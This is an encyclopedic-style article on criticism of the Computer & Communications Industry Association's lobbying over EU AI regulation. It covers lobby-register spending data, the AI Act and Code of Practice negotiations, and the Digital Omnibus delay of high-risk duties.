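# Criticism of the Computer and Communications Industry Association's lobbying on AI

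## CCIA, its critics and the EU lobby register

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a trade association of technology and communications companies based in Washington. Its members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, and it lobbies for them in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. It began lobbying on artificial intelligence when the EU and several US states started writing laws on it. Lobbying watchdogs, AI safety advocates and journalists say the technology industry's lobbying weakens the protections in those laws. CCIA says it defends innovation and workable rules. Most critics refer to "Big Tech", a loose name for the largest US technology companies, and only sometimes to CCIA. The distinction matters most when discussing lobbying spending, because the large budgets in Brussels belong to CCIA's members and not to CCIA.

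### The association

Seven heads of technology companies founded CCIA in 1972, and much of its early work opposed dominant firms. CCIA says it gained access to records in the US Justice Department's case against IBM and worked with regulators before a judge ruled in 1999 that Microsoft had abused its operating-system monopoly. Its members now include several companies accused of abusing their own market dominance.

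CCIA opened a Brussels office in 2009 and lobbies the EU institutions there as CCIA Europe. The office began with one person and had four full-time staff five years later and nine in 2024, its head, Daniel Friedlaender, wrote in an anniversary article for CCIA (2024). He attributes the growth to the EU's legislative activity, which produced over seventy major new laws that apply to the sector in the last term alone. Membership is still growing. Airbnb joined in March 2026, according to CCIA (2026), and so did Nscale, an AI infrastructure company that CCIA (2026) said would add expertise.

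Companies pay a trade association to represent them collectively. Its staff write position papers, meet officials and answer public consultations when members' interests are close enough for a common position. CCIA, which calls itself "a unified voice for the digital sector", also goes to court and publishes economic research. Its members also lobby under their own names, hire consultancies and sit in other associations. A CCIA paper is therefore good evidence of what the association asked for but weaker evidence of what any one member wanted. Likewise, CCIA is not responsible for a campaign that Meta runs in its own name.

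### The critics

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) in Brussels and LobbyControl in Cologne, produced nearly all the figures in this dispute. CEO studies and challenges corporate influence on EU policy, and LobbyControl does similar work on Germany and the EU. Together they run LobbyFacts, a database that archives the EU's lobby register. LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a joint publication with CEO, calls for a legally binding register with real sanctions, an end to privileged access for industry, and "firewalls" that would limit officials' contact with technology lobbyists as existing rules limit contact with the tobacco industry.

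LobbyControl is funded by membership fees and by donations from individuals and foundations, and in 2021 it named the Schöpflin Stiftung, a foundation, as a current supporter (Bank, Duffy et al., *The Lobby Network*, 2021). CEO and LobbyControl are both listed in the EU register, whose rules normally require NGOs to publish their whole budget and to name any funder who gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of that budget. Both groups want less corporate influence, and high totals help their case. The underlying numbers, however, come from the companies' own declarations. The watchdogs use their own judgement to decide which organisations count as "digital" and which entries to discard as implausible.

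*Innovation or irrelevance*, by the Dutch research centre SOMO, makes the broader charge that the largest technology companies have gone well beyond ordinary engagement with lawmakers to derail or weaken EU laws. AI safety groups worry about severe harm from the most advanced models and want binding duties for developers, such as the safety protocols in New York's RAISE Act. Their dispute with CCIA is more about the content of bills than the size of lobbying budgets.

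### The AI Act in outline

The European dispute centres on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, which imposes stricter duties on riskier uses. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or grade students, remain legal, but their providers must manage risks, document the system, check the quality of its data and make human oversight possible. Chatbots face a lighter requirement that users be able to know they are dealing with a machine. Most other systems face few or no new obligations. General-purpose AI models can be used for many tasks and so fit badly into a scheme based on use. The Act therefore places separate duties on their providers, who must supply technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training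 data. For the most capable models, which the Act treats as a possible "systemic risk", providers must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Much of the lobbying concerns which systems and models each set of duties covers and when the duties begin.

### What lobbyists declare

The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission jointly run the EU Transparency Register. Registration is legally voluntary, but a serious lobbyist can hardly avoid it, because Commissioners and their private offices meet only registered organisations and the Parliament requires registration for long-term access passes. Under the register's *Guidelines*, a company or trade association must list the laws it wants to influence, the people who work on those laws, its memberships, the consultancies it hires and an estimate of its yearly lobbying costs.

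That estimate combines salaries, office costs, campaigns, travel, consultants' fees and part of any membership fees. Much of it depends on dividing up shared expenses. In the official example, an organisation has 25 employees and office costs of €100,000. Its lobbying takes up the equivalent of five full-time employees, so it declares a fifth of the office costs, €20,000. Registrants choose a band, such as €400,000 to €499,999, because an exact total would suggest more precision than such sums have.

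The watchdogs calculate totals by adding up the lower end of each organisation's band. Bank and colleagues made an exception for the bottom band, up to €9,999, where they used the midpoint. An organisation in the €400,000 band counts as €400,000 even if it spent almost €100,000 more. Meta declares "€10 million+" and counts as €10 million, even if it spent far more. If every organisation declared its spending honestly, the totals would be minimums. The method also makes growth look uneven, because a company whose costs rise from €499,000 to €500,000 adds €100,000 to the sector's total.

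Organisations are responsible for the accuracy of their own entries in the register. The register's secretariat screens new entries, investigates complaints and can remove an organisation for up to two years, but it cannot impose fines. In 2021 Bank and colleagues considered the register the best data available and improving in quality. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025) called it "riddled with inaccurate data".

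A complaint that the two groups filed after that 2025 publication led to changes worth €47.7 million across all sectors, and the secretariat concluded that nine corporate lobbies had substantially under-reported. But additions came to only €2.45 million. Reductions made up €23.1 million and the removal of whole entries another €22.2 million, so about 95% of the corrected money had been declared in excess. The watchdogs' emphasis on under-reporting fits poorly with these figures, but it is partly defensible. They discard implausibly high entries before calculating totals (16 out of 189 in 2026), while a company that under-reports enough to fall below their threshold never appears on the list. LobbyControl named Nestlé and Yara among the lobbies that had to correct their entries upwards, but no technology company.

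Bank and colleagues pointed out that declarations in the EU register frequently leave out lobbying of national governments, which vote on EU laws in the Council. CCIA Europe does such work. In Ireland's own register, Lobbying.ie, the entry *Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe)* records a meeting with a member of the Irish parliament about the AI Act's implementation and compliance deadlines.

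### The sector's spending

In 2021 Bank and colleagues identified 612 companies, groups and associations that lobbied the EU on digital policy, with declared spending of just over €97 million a year. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl later put the total at €113 million for 2023 and €151 million for 2025, an increase of 33.6%, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. The published increase from 2021 to 2025 is 55.6%. Each budget covers the last financial year for which the organisation has closed its accounts, so the 2025 total mostly reflects spending from before 2025.

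Most of the recent rise in spending seems to have paid for more lobbyists. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports 890 full-time lobbyists in 2025, up 27% from 699 in 2023. Spending per lobbyist rose only from about €162,000 to €170,000. The number of lobbying organisations has also grown, to 733 in 2025 according to TechCentral.ie (2025). That figure is only loosely comparable with the earlier 612, because the earlier count included 84 companies with no register entry and therefore no declared budget.

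The €151 million figure covers the entire digital industry, but the press tended to attribute it all to the largest companies, as in The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report* and Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*. The ten largest spenders declared €49 million of it, up from €40 million two years before, Kroet reported for Euronews. Those ten included the Spanish telecoms group Telefónica. Spending outside the top ten grew from roughly €73 million in 2023 to €102 million in 2025, an increase of about 40%, which was faster than the growth within the top ten.

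The largest companies stand out over a longer period. Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon together spent €7.3 million on EU lobbying in 2013 and almost €23 million in 2021, according to Bank and colleagues. SOMO's figure for the same five in 2025 is above €35 million. At least four of them belong to CCIA.

For their June 2026 study, CEO and LobbyControl counted only technology organisations that declare lobby budgets of at least €1 million each. There were 23 of them on 11 May 2026, with a total of €73 million. This figure is not comparable with the earlier €151 million, which included hundreds of smaller budgets. The total for the top spenders was €26.7 million, or 57.8%, higher than in 2020. Amazon accounted for €7.25 million of that increase, Apple for €6 million and Meta for €5.75 million, so these three CCIA members produced about 70% of the growth.

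LobbyControl calls technology's total "by far" the highest of any sector. The finance industry declared €66.75 million on the same basis, a difference of 9%, which could in principle be due to the width of the bands in which spending is declared. Technology's lead over energy (€52 million) and chemicals (€46.5 million) is much more certain.

### CCIA's own budget

CCIA accounts for a small share of the technology sector's declared spending on EU lobbying. Its archived register entry, LobbyFacts' *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)*, shows a 2018 budget of €400,000 to €499,999, four full-time lobbyists and 49 meetings with the Commission. The entry stops in September 2021, when the register changed its format. Using the lower end of the budget range, Bank and colleagues ranked CCIA fourth among technology trade associations, with 0.4% of the sector's total. DigitalEurope,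 whose members included Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple, came first with €1.25 million, followed by DOT Europe and BSA with €500,000 each. Facebook alone declared nearly fourteen times as much as CCIA, and Airbnb, which joined CCIA Europe five years later, declared €700,000.

Meta has since reached €10 million. DigitalEurope added €1.2 million to its budget and made the 2025 list of the ten largest spenders, but CCIA was not on it. The text of the 2026 study gives no budget for CCIA and names it only for its demands on the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 proposals to amend the AI Act and other digital laws.

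CCIA Europe probably spends more today than its 2018 band indicates, since it had nine staff by 2024. At the 2018 rate of €100,000 to €125,000 per lobbyist, nine full-time lobbyists would cost €0.9 million to €1.1 million a year, about a tenth of what Meta declares. This is a guess, and some of the staff may not be lobbyists.

Members' lobbying budgets can't be added to CCIA's own to measure its lobbying power, because some of the same money appears in both. Suppose a company pays an association €100,000 a year and the association spends 60% of its time on EU lobbying. The company must declare €60,000 of the fee as a lobbying cost, and the association declares the same €60,000 when it spends it on its lobbyists. The EU Transparency Register openly permits this double counting so that no one's spending is underestimated.

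The sector totals also contain some of this overlap, though probably not much, because the ten trade associations that Bank and colleagues ranked declared only about €3.5 million together. The larger objection to adding the budgets is that Amazon's or Meta's money also pays for lobbying on competition, privacy or taxation, some of it through rival associations. LobbyControl's *Lobby network of the top 20 companies* lists CCIA as one name among dozens. The membership does show that the companies behind CCIA can pursue the same demand through several channels at once, which no published budget measures.

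*American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) reported on a *Financial Times* analysis from the autumn of 2026, which found that Google, Apple and Amazon each had more meetings with Parliament and Commission officials than any single European company. Amazon and Meta spent close to €10 million each, Apple €8 million, Microsoft €7 million and Google €4.5 million. Google had declared €5.75 million in 2021, so spending has not risen at all of the largest companies.

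Kitson also cited a separate count by the Dutch site Emerce of Commission meetings between 2025 and September 2026. Registered American companies averaged 5.5 meetings each and European ones 2.4. The ratio falls from more than two to 1.6 if US groups with a registered European address are excluded. Such addresses are common. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* notes that Google appears in the register as an Irish company. Both analyses concern companies, and Kitson's account does not mention CCIA.

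Journalists have mostly asked the companies, not their associations, about the spending figures. Euronews, for instance, asked Meta, Microsoft and Apple for comment on the 2025 study. CCIA was invited to answer CEO on two other publications, one about the Digital Omnibus and one about addictive social media. It declined to comment, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *CCIA did not respond*. Friedlaender's anniversary article, written a year before the €151 million figure appeared, comes closest to a defence, which is that more regulation means more work for the people who follow it. This is plausible for a period in which the EU passed the AI Act and dozens of other digital laws. It would explain the growth in lobbying across the sector, but not the gap between Meta's budget and everyone else's.

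## The AI Act negotiations and the code for general-purpose AI, 2021–2025

Declared budgets don't show whom a company's lobbyists met or what they asked for. On the AI Act, most of the evidence for that comes from two investigations that CEO published in 2023 and one that it published with LobbyControl in April 2025. These cover individual companies, including some CCIA members, and other trade associations, but CCIA does not appear in their text. CCIA's own position, set out in press releases and position papers, was close to what those companies asked for in private.

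### Meetings with the Parliament

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council then worked out their own positions. Schyns (2023) studied the lobbying at this stage in *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, written for CEO. The study draws on documents CEO had requested from the Commission and from Sweden's representation to the EU, about a dozen interviews with Brussels insiders and experts, and a count of the meetings that members of the Parliament had declared.

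By mid-January 2023, members had declared 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 lobbyists. Companies had 391 of these meetings and trade associations had 174, together 56% of the total. Academics and civil society groups together had about a quarter.

The 56% covers business of every kind, and Siemens, Bosch and Huawei were all among the ten most frequent visitors. Google had the most meetings, with 28, followed by the European consumer organisation BEUC, with 18. Microsoft had 14 and Meta 10, so the three technology companies together accounted for about 5% of the total. DOT Europe, with nine, was the only technology trade association in the top ten. CCIA was not on that list, so it had at most nine declared meetings. The count is good evidence that business met members far more often than public-interest groups did, but much weaker evidence that the largest technology companies crowded everyone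 else out.

Schyns also describes large gaps in the data. Only the members responsible for a file had to declare their meetings, and some did so only after CEO contacted them. Members' assistants, who do much of the drafting, declare nothing. The far-right Identity and Democracy group had declared no meetings on AI. Parties on the right reported most of the industry meetings and few of the civil society ones, so missing reports from that side probably make the industry share look too low. No comparable data exist for the Council, because national diplomats do not have to declare whom they meet.

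### Rules for general-purpose AI

The Commission's proposal left out general-purpose AI because it regulated only high-risk uses. In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed duties for providers of such systems. Google told the Commission that this shifted the whole burden onto providers and that some of the requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft argued in a letter to the Czech presidency that nobody could comply with rules for high-risk uses without knowing the tool's purpose. BSA, a software association that Microsoft founded, urged the EU institutions to reject the proposals, and the US government circulated a paper with similar objections.

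The companies had a reasonable point, because the same model can draft a recipe or rank job applicants, and its provider may never learn how it is used. But a business that uses the model to rank applicants usually cannot inspect the training data or correct a bias in the model, so a law that puts all the duties on that business makes it responsible for faults that only the provider can fix. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who heads the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked small firms in the alliance's network to sign BSA's letter. The alliance advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small firms.

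In December 2022 the Council adopted a position that left the rules for general-purpose AI to a later Commission act, at least a year and a half away. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that the lobbying had "generated the desired results". Schyns reaches the same conclusion, while conceding that the Council's secrecy makes it hard to trace exactly how the lobbying worked. But minutes that the Observatory obtained show that governments were already divided in May 2022, with some opposed to covering these systems at all. Postponement is a common way to settle such a split, and the Council might have chosen it with much less lobbying.

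The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made postponement harder to defend. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed duties for providers of "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Providers would have to demonstrate the foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and the environment. Providers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

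Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that members of the Parliament declared 277 meetings on AI between January and mid-October 2023, 185 of them (two-thirds) with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The Commission figures show the greatest imbalance in the group's research and are also the most reliable, because the Commission has to publish its senior officials' meetings. Like the earlier count, they include industries other than technology.

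CEO obtained papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta had sent to governments during the trilogues, the closed talks in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree a final text. Google wanted rules only for the most capable foundation models, and only where customers put them to high-risk uses. Microsoft asked negotiators to delete references to independent experts. Both companies opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training material. Meta sent a 134-page table that set its own wording beside the three institutions' texts, article by article. Few civil society groups have the staff to produce such a table.

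In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected tighter regulation of foundation models, and the talks stalled. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, a statement issued as negotiators met again in December, attributed this turnaround to "Big Tech's intense lobbying". *Byte by byte* supports a more complicated explanation, in which European governments and companies had their own reasons to want lighter rules. France hoped to build its own AI industry around the start-up Mistral AI, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French minister and co-founding adviser of Mistral, helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies opposed the rules. The large US companies stood to gain from the rejection, but Corporate Europe Observatory's documents do not show that they caused it.

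CEO's evidence is stronger on high-risk systems, where companies made a specific request and got something close to it. Under the Commission's proposal, any system used in a listed area such as employment or education counted as high-risk. Technology companies had long asked to assess risk themselves. In October 2023 negotiators agreed in principle on a filter that let providers decide whether their system posed a significant risk, although the Parliament's legal service had warned that this gave providers too much discretion. However, the Parliament had already put a version of the filter into its text before the final talks.

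### What CCIA asked for

CCIA publicly made the same argument that Google and Microsoft had made in their papers. In *AI Act*, a press release on the Parliament's June 2023 vote, CCIA Europe complained that members had departed from the Act's original approach and called for a law covering only specific applications "that pose a clear threat". Its position paper for the trilogues, *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023), welcomed some of the changes made by the Parliament and the Council. The paper's first recommendation was to keep regulation in proportion to risk.

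In September 2023 CCIA Europe led 15 associations in a joint statement asking that rules for general-purpose AI and foundation models apply only to high-risk applications and not to "the underlying technology as such", according to CCIA's announcement. A copy published by the German digital association BVDW (2023) shows that the other signatories included national associations from Lithuania, Slovakia and Poland, as well as BSA, DOT Europe and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which CEO had counted among the most frequent visitors to the Parliament.

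This statement is the clearest connection between CCIA and the campaign that CEO describes. CCIA organised the coalition behind it, and its demand that the law address the risk of applications and not the technology matched what Microsoft had told the Commission in March. But CCIA signed and published the statement openly, so the statement does not support the charge of covert lobbying.

CCIA also did not get its main demand, since the final Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI regardless of how customers use the model. The industry did better on the extent of those duties, as the heaviest apply only to the most capable models. This is close to Microsoft's position in October 2023, when it asked negotiators to focus only on those models.

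### The complaint about "covert misleading ways"

The section of Schyns's study titled "Covert misleading ways" takes its name from a complaint about lobbying on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, not the AI Act. Paul Tang, Christel Schaldemose and René Repasi, three social-democratic members of the European Parliament, sent the complaint to the Parliament's president. Schyns connects it with Allied for Startups, SME Connect and other organisations funded by large technology companies, but not with CCIA.

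The three members did name CCIA in a second set of complaints, filed with the EU Transparency Register in October 2022. Lomas (2022) reported in *Big Tech and industry lobby groups accused in EU transparency complaints* that the members accused Google, Amazon and Meta of lobbying through other organisations without revealing their own role. These complaints concerned the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, a law on the market power of large platforms. Besides CCIA, they covered the advertising association IAB Europe and three groups that speak for start-ups or small businesses.

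The case against CCIA involved Targeting Startups, a campaign that had no entry of its own in the register. CCIA told Lomas that it had signed a few of the campaign's joint statements along with many other organisations, but had never financed the campaign or taken part in its internal work. Google and Amazon also denied breaking the rules.

No sanction followed. The *Annual report on the functioning of the Transparency Register 2022* records 55 admissible complaints that year, 11 of them still open in December, and no measures against any registrant. According to the EU Transparency Register, in 2023 the secretariat closed ten older complaints after the organisations corrected their entries or gave satisfactory explanations, and another investigation ended with the organisation leaving the register. The secretariat again imposed no measures. The annual reports do not name the organisations,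 so they do not show whether CCIA had to correct anything.

The lack of a sanction is only weak evidence in CCIA's favour. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman calls on EU Transparency Register Secretariat to improve how it investigates* (2024), which arose from a different case, found maladministration in the handling of complaints and asked for more thorough investigations. The allegation against CCIA remains unproven and did not concern AI.

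### Access to the drafting of the Code

The negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023 and left much of the detail on general-purpose AI to a Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's binding duties. The Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the Code. They began in September 2024 and took comments from about 1,000 participants, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). The first draft appeared in November 2024, and Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the next two to 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025.

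*Coded for Privileged Access*, the joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that model providers had a separate route into this process through dedicated workshops, to which the working group chairs invited them. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of those invited. They included the CCIA members Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, as well as Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral and a few other European providers were also invited.

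About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops and, according to the investigation's sources, never received the promised minutes. In the general meetings they submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop and got one after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

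Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage through the same channels. The second claim is hard to reconcile with a series of workshops open only to providers. A better defence would be that the providers must carry out the measures and know what is technically possible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement to CEO as a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers.

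Opinion outside the two watchdogs was divided. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some civil society groups alleged privileged access for US companies, while others praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow. An organisation with one person working on the code can make less use of a formal right to comment than a company with a policy team.

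### What changed between the second and third drafts

The most important part of the 2025 investigation is its comparison of drafts, because access matters less if it did not affect the text. The clearest example is "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The second draft listed it among the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models had to assess and reduce, rather than the additional risks they could merely consider. Google and Microsoft asked for its removal, in identical wording, in confidential papers sent to EU governments. The third draft moved it to the optional group, so providers would need to examine it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

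CEO and LobbyControl infer from the identical wording that the two companies coordinated. They very likely did, though the wording does not show how. One company may have copied the other, or both may have used a text from a trade association. The investigation does not trace the wording to any association and contains no evidence that CCIA wrote it.

The companies also had a legal argument for removing discrimination from the list. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and much discrimination by AI comes from ordinary systems with biased data. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the drafters could have kept discrimination on the list. They chose the reading the companies preferred. The papers cannot show whether they did so because of the lobbying or because they found the legal argument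 convincing.

The copyright measures changed in a similar way. The earlier text required providers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others, while the third draft asked for reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. The third draft also replaced a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model with reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. Google and Microsoft had objected that the earlier measures reversed the burden of proof. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes the changes more neutrally, as a streamlined structure and refined commitments.

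### The consultants and the Ombudsman

Three outside organisations helped the AI Office, the Commission unit in charge of the Code, to run the process. CEO and LobbyControl found that all three had ties to model providers. Wavestone, a French consultancy, helped companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, when it was already working on the Code. Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought the Italian consultancy Intellera. The corporate members of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

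The consultants organised meetings, collected questions and, according to the investigation's sources, reviewed or summarised written comments, but they did not draft the Code. Summarising was the sensitive task, because the chairs could hardly read every submission closely and a summary affects which objections they notice. CEO and LobbyControl found no distorted summaries. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic.

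Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the two groups complained to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025 and claimed that the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns. The Ombudswoman can find maladministration and recommend changes but cannot annul a contract. The complaint concerns the Commission's choice of contractors and does not accuse CCIA or its members of breaking a rule.

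### CCIA and its critics on the Code

Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, told CEO that the Commission was trying to help business but was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". He also pointed to pressure from the Trump administration, which had sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. At the end of June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) alleged that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as drafting neared completion. By then the public rounds of comment were over, and other participants had little chance to respond.

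Criticism also came from the Centre for European Policy, a think tank that generally favours markets. Its *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, by Küsters, warned that the influence of large US companies could produce a meaningless document that merely approved what they already did. These critics all wrote about the companies or the Commission, and did not accuse CCIA of having privileged access.

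CCIA thought the same draft was far too strict. Its senior policy manager, Boniface de Champris, told Euronews (2025) in March that the third draft was only a limited improvement on its "highly problematic predecessor". De Champris said that the copyright and transparency obligations threatened trade secrets, that the external risk assessments were burdensome and that companies still lacked legal certainty. When the final Code appeared in July, CCIA Europe objected that it still imposed a "disproportionate burden" on AI providers.

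On copyright, CCIA was asking for more concessions after the drafters had already made several. Its objection to external assessment is harder to judge. Outside evaluators need access to valuable and confidential models, and a badly designed requirement could add cost and delay without finding much. But if only providers assess their models, regulators depend on the judgement of companies that want to sell those models. Microsoft had tried to remove independent experts from the Act itself in 2023, so CCIA's objection continued an earlier industry demand.

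CCIA's members split over whether to sign the Code. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players* reported that Meta and Google were still undecided a day after publication. Google later signed, as did Amazon and Microsoft, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. Meta refused. Two of CCIA's largest members accepted a Code that the association had called disproportionate. CCIA's own public position, which by then included a call to delay the AI Act, was closer to Meta's.

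## The Digital Omnibus and the delay of the AI Act, 2025–2026

The call for a delay succeeded within a year. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a pair of bills. The one amending the AI Act became law in the summer of 2026. The EU institutions are still working on the other, which amends the GDPR and several laws on data and cybersecurity. CEO and LobbyControl argue that large technology companies and their associations shaped both bills, and this time they quote CCIA by name.

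### Eight changes and three quotations

Their evidence comes from *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), a January study in which the two groups selected eight changes in the Commission's proposal and compared them with lobbying papers. For each change, they printed the legal wording, described its likely effects and quoted papers that had asked for something similar. Most of these papers came from the Commission's public consultation, and the rest from the German lobby register or CEO's own collection. The Good Lobby (2026), which also campaigns on lobbying, counted close matches with the technology industry's positions in seven of the eight cases.

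The study quotes CCIA on the use of personal data to train AI, automated decisions and the delay of the AI Act. The quotations are accurate and all come from CCIA Europe's October response to the consultation (CCIA Europe, 2025). In the same response, CCIA also agreed with the Commission on other points, asking for permission to use sensitive data to correct bias in all AI systems and for the repeal of the EU's cookie-consent rule. The study covers both subjects but quotes Google, Microsoft and another association instead.

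A bigger problem is that CEO and LobbyControl started from what the Commission proposed and then looked for lobbyists who had wanted it. This method will nearly always find someone, and it misses the requests that the Commission did not adopt. To judge CCIA's influence, one has to start from CCIA's own list of requests and see what happened to each.

### Training AI on personal data

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. Another basis, "legitimate interest", lets a company use data without consent if it has a legitimate purpose that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh. AI developers often rely on it, but its use for training is legally disputed. CCIA complained that national data protection authorities took conflicting approaches and that this delayed product launches. The authorities' joint body, the European Data Protection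 Board, had issued an opinion, but it was not binding. CCIA therefore wanted the EU to "reaffirm the role of legitimate interest" and give companies the same answer across the EU.

The Commission proposed a new GDPR article, 88c, that would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The proposal is close in substance to CCIA's request, though worded differently. CEO and LobbyControl themselves write that almost every trade association and company lobbied on the subject, so the match is better evidence about the sector than about CCIA.

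CCIA also asked for permission to use sensitive data, such as information about health or political beliefs, where the data were manifestly public. The Commission's narrower text required developers to take measures against collecting such data and to remove any they found, unless removal took disproportionate effort.

### Automated decisions

The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person, such as refusing a loan. The Commission proposed to allow them whenever a contract made them necessary, even if a human could have decided instead. In the passage that the study quotes on this point, CCIA observes only that the definitions in the GDPR, the AI Act and the law on platform work "often overlap". CCIA proposed a consistent definition or, failing that, guidelines for regulators, neither of which would have loosened the restriction.

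CEO and LobbyControl concede that insurers seem to have been decisive in changing the rule on automated decisions. Insurance Europe, the insurers' association, had asked the EU to treat the rule as a right that individuals can invoke rather than as a prohibition. The two groups add that large technology companies would still benefit, for example by replacing the people who review social media posts. That may be true of Meta, but a company can benefit from a change that somebody else obtained, so the passage adds almost nothing to the case against CCIA.

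### The delay, with dates

The delay is the best of the three matches. Under the original AI Act, the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and education would have begun on 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in products covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, a year later. Companies expected to rely on technical standards, which turn the Act's general duties into detailed specifications. In October 2025 CCIA called the timetable "unworkable" because the standards would not be complete before mid-2026. Its first priority was to delay the Act until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance, codes of practice or standards became available. This request had no end date, so slow work on the standards could have postponed the duties indefinitely.

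The Commission also tied the start to the standards but gave companies less time. The law firm CMS explained in *Digital omnibus on AI* that the duties would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available for high-risk uses, and 12 months after for products. They would begin no later than 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for products, so the duties for high-risk uses could be delayed by at most 16 months. The proposal left the duties for general-purpose AI models in force.

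CCIA then changed its request in its January 2026 *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI*, which called the Commission's mechanism "complex and arbitrary" and asked for the two latest dates to become fixed. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they don't depend on when the standards are ready, which had been CCIA's reason for a delay. If the standards arrive in the autumn of 2027, companies will have a few weeks to apply them.

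Parliament and Council negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law took effect in July. It sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as CCIA had asked in January.

The law relaxes some rules but also adds a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. It exempts machinery from the direct application of the AI Act, a concession that matters much more to Europe's industrial manufacturers than to CCIA's best-known members.

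### Other explanations for the delay

Others also supported a delay, including the Trump administration. DigitalEurope told the consultation that the high-risk duties should not apply until at least 12 months after the standards were published, almost the same proposal as CCIA's. Meta wanted a pause long enough for "meaningful reforms". Daniel Abbou, president of the European AI Forum, called the extension a response to a "long-standing demand by numerous European start-ups". CCIA's contribution cannot be separated from theirs using the published documents.

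The idea of a delay also predated the document that CEO and LobbyControl quote. On 9 July 2025, 43 associations wrote to the Commission to oppose any mechanism to "stop the clock" on the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. While the consultation was still open, *Digital Omnibus* (2025), on the legal news site JD Supra, mentioned reports that the Commission was preparing a possible pause. CCIA's October response therefore can't have given the Commission the idea, though CCIA's earlier calls for a delay may have helped to keep it under consideration.

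The standards were late. *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, notes that the Commission acknowledged this in its proposal. Euronews reported that the Commission also blamed member states for slow implementation. CCIA said in May 2026 that the standards were still missing. A regulator has a reason to move a deadline that companies can't sensibly prepare for, even without lobbying.

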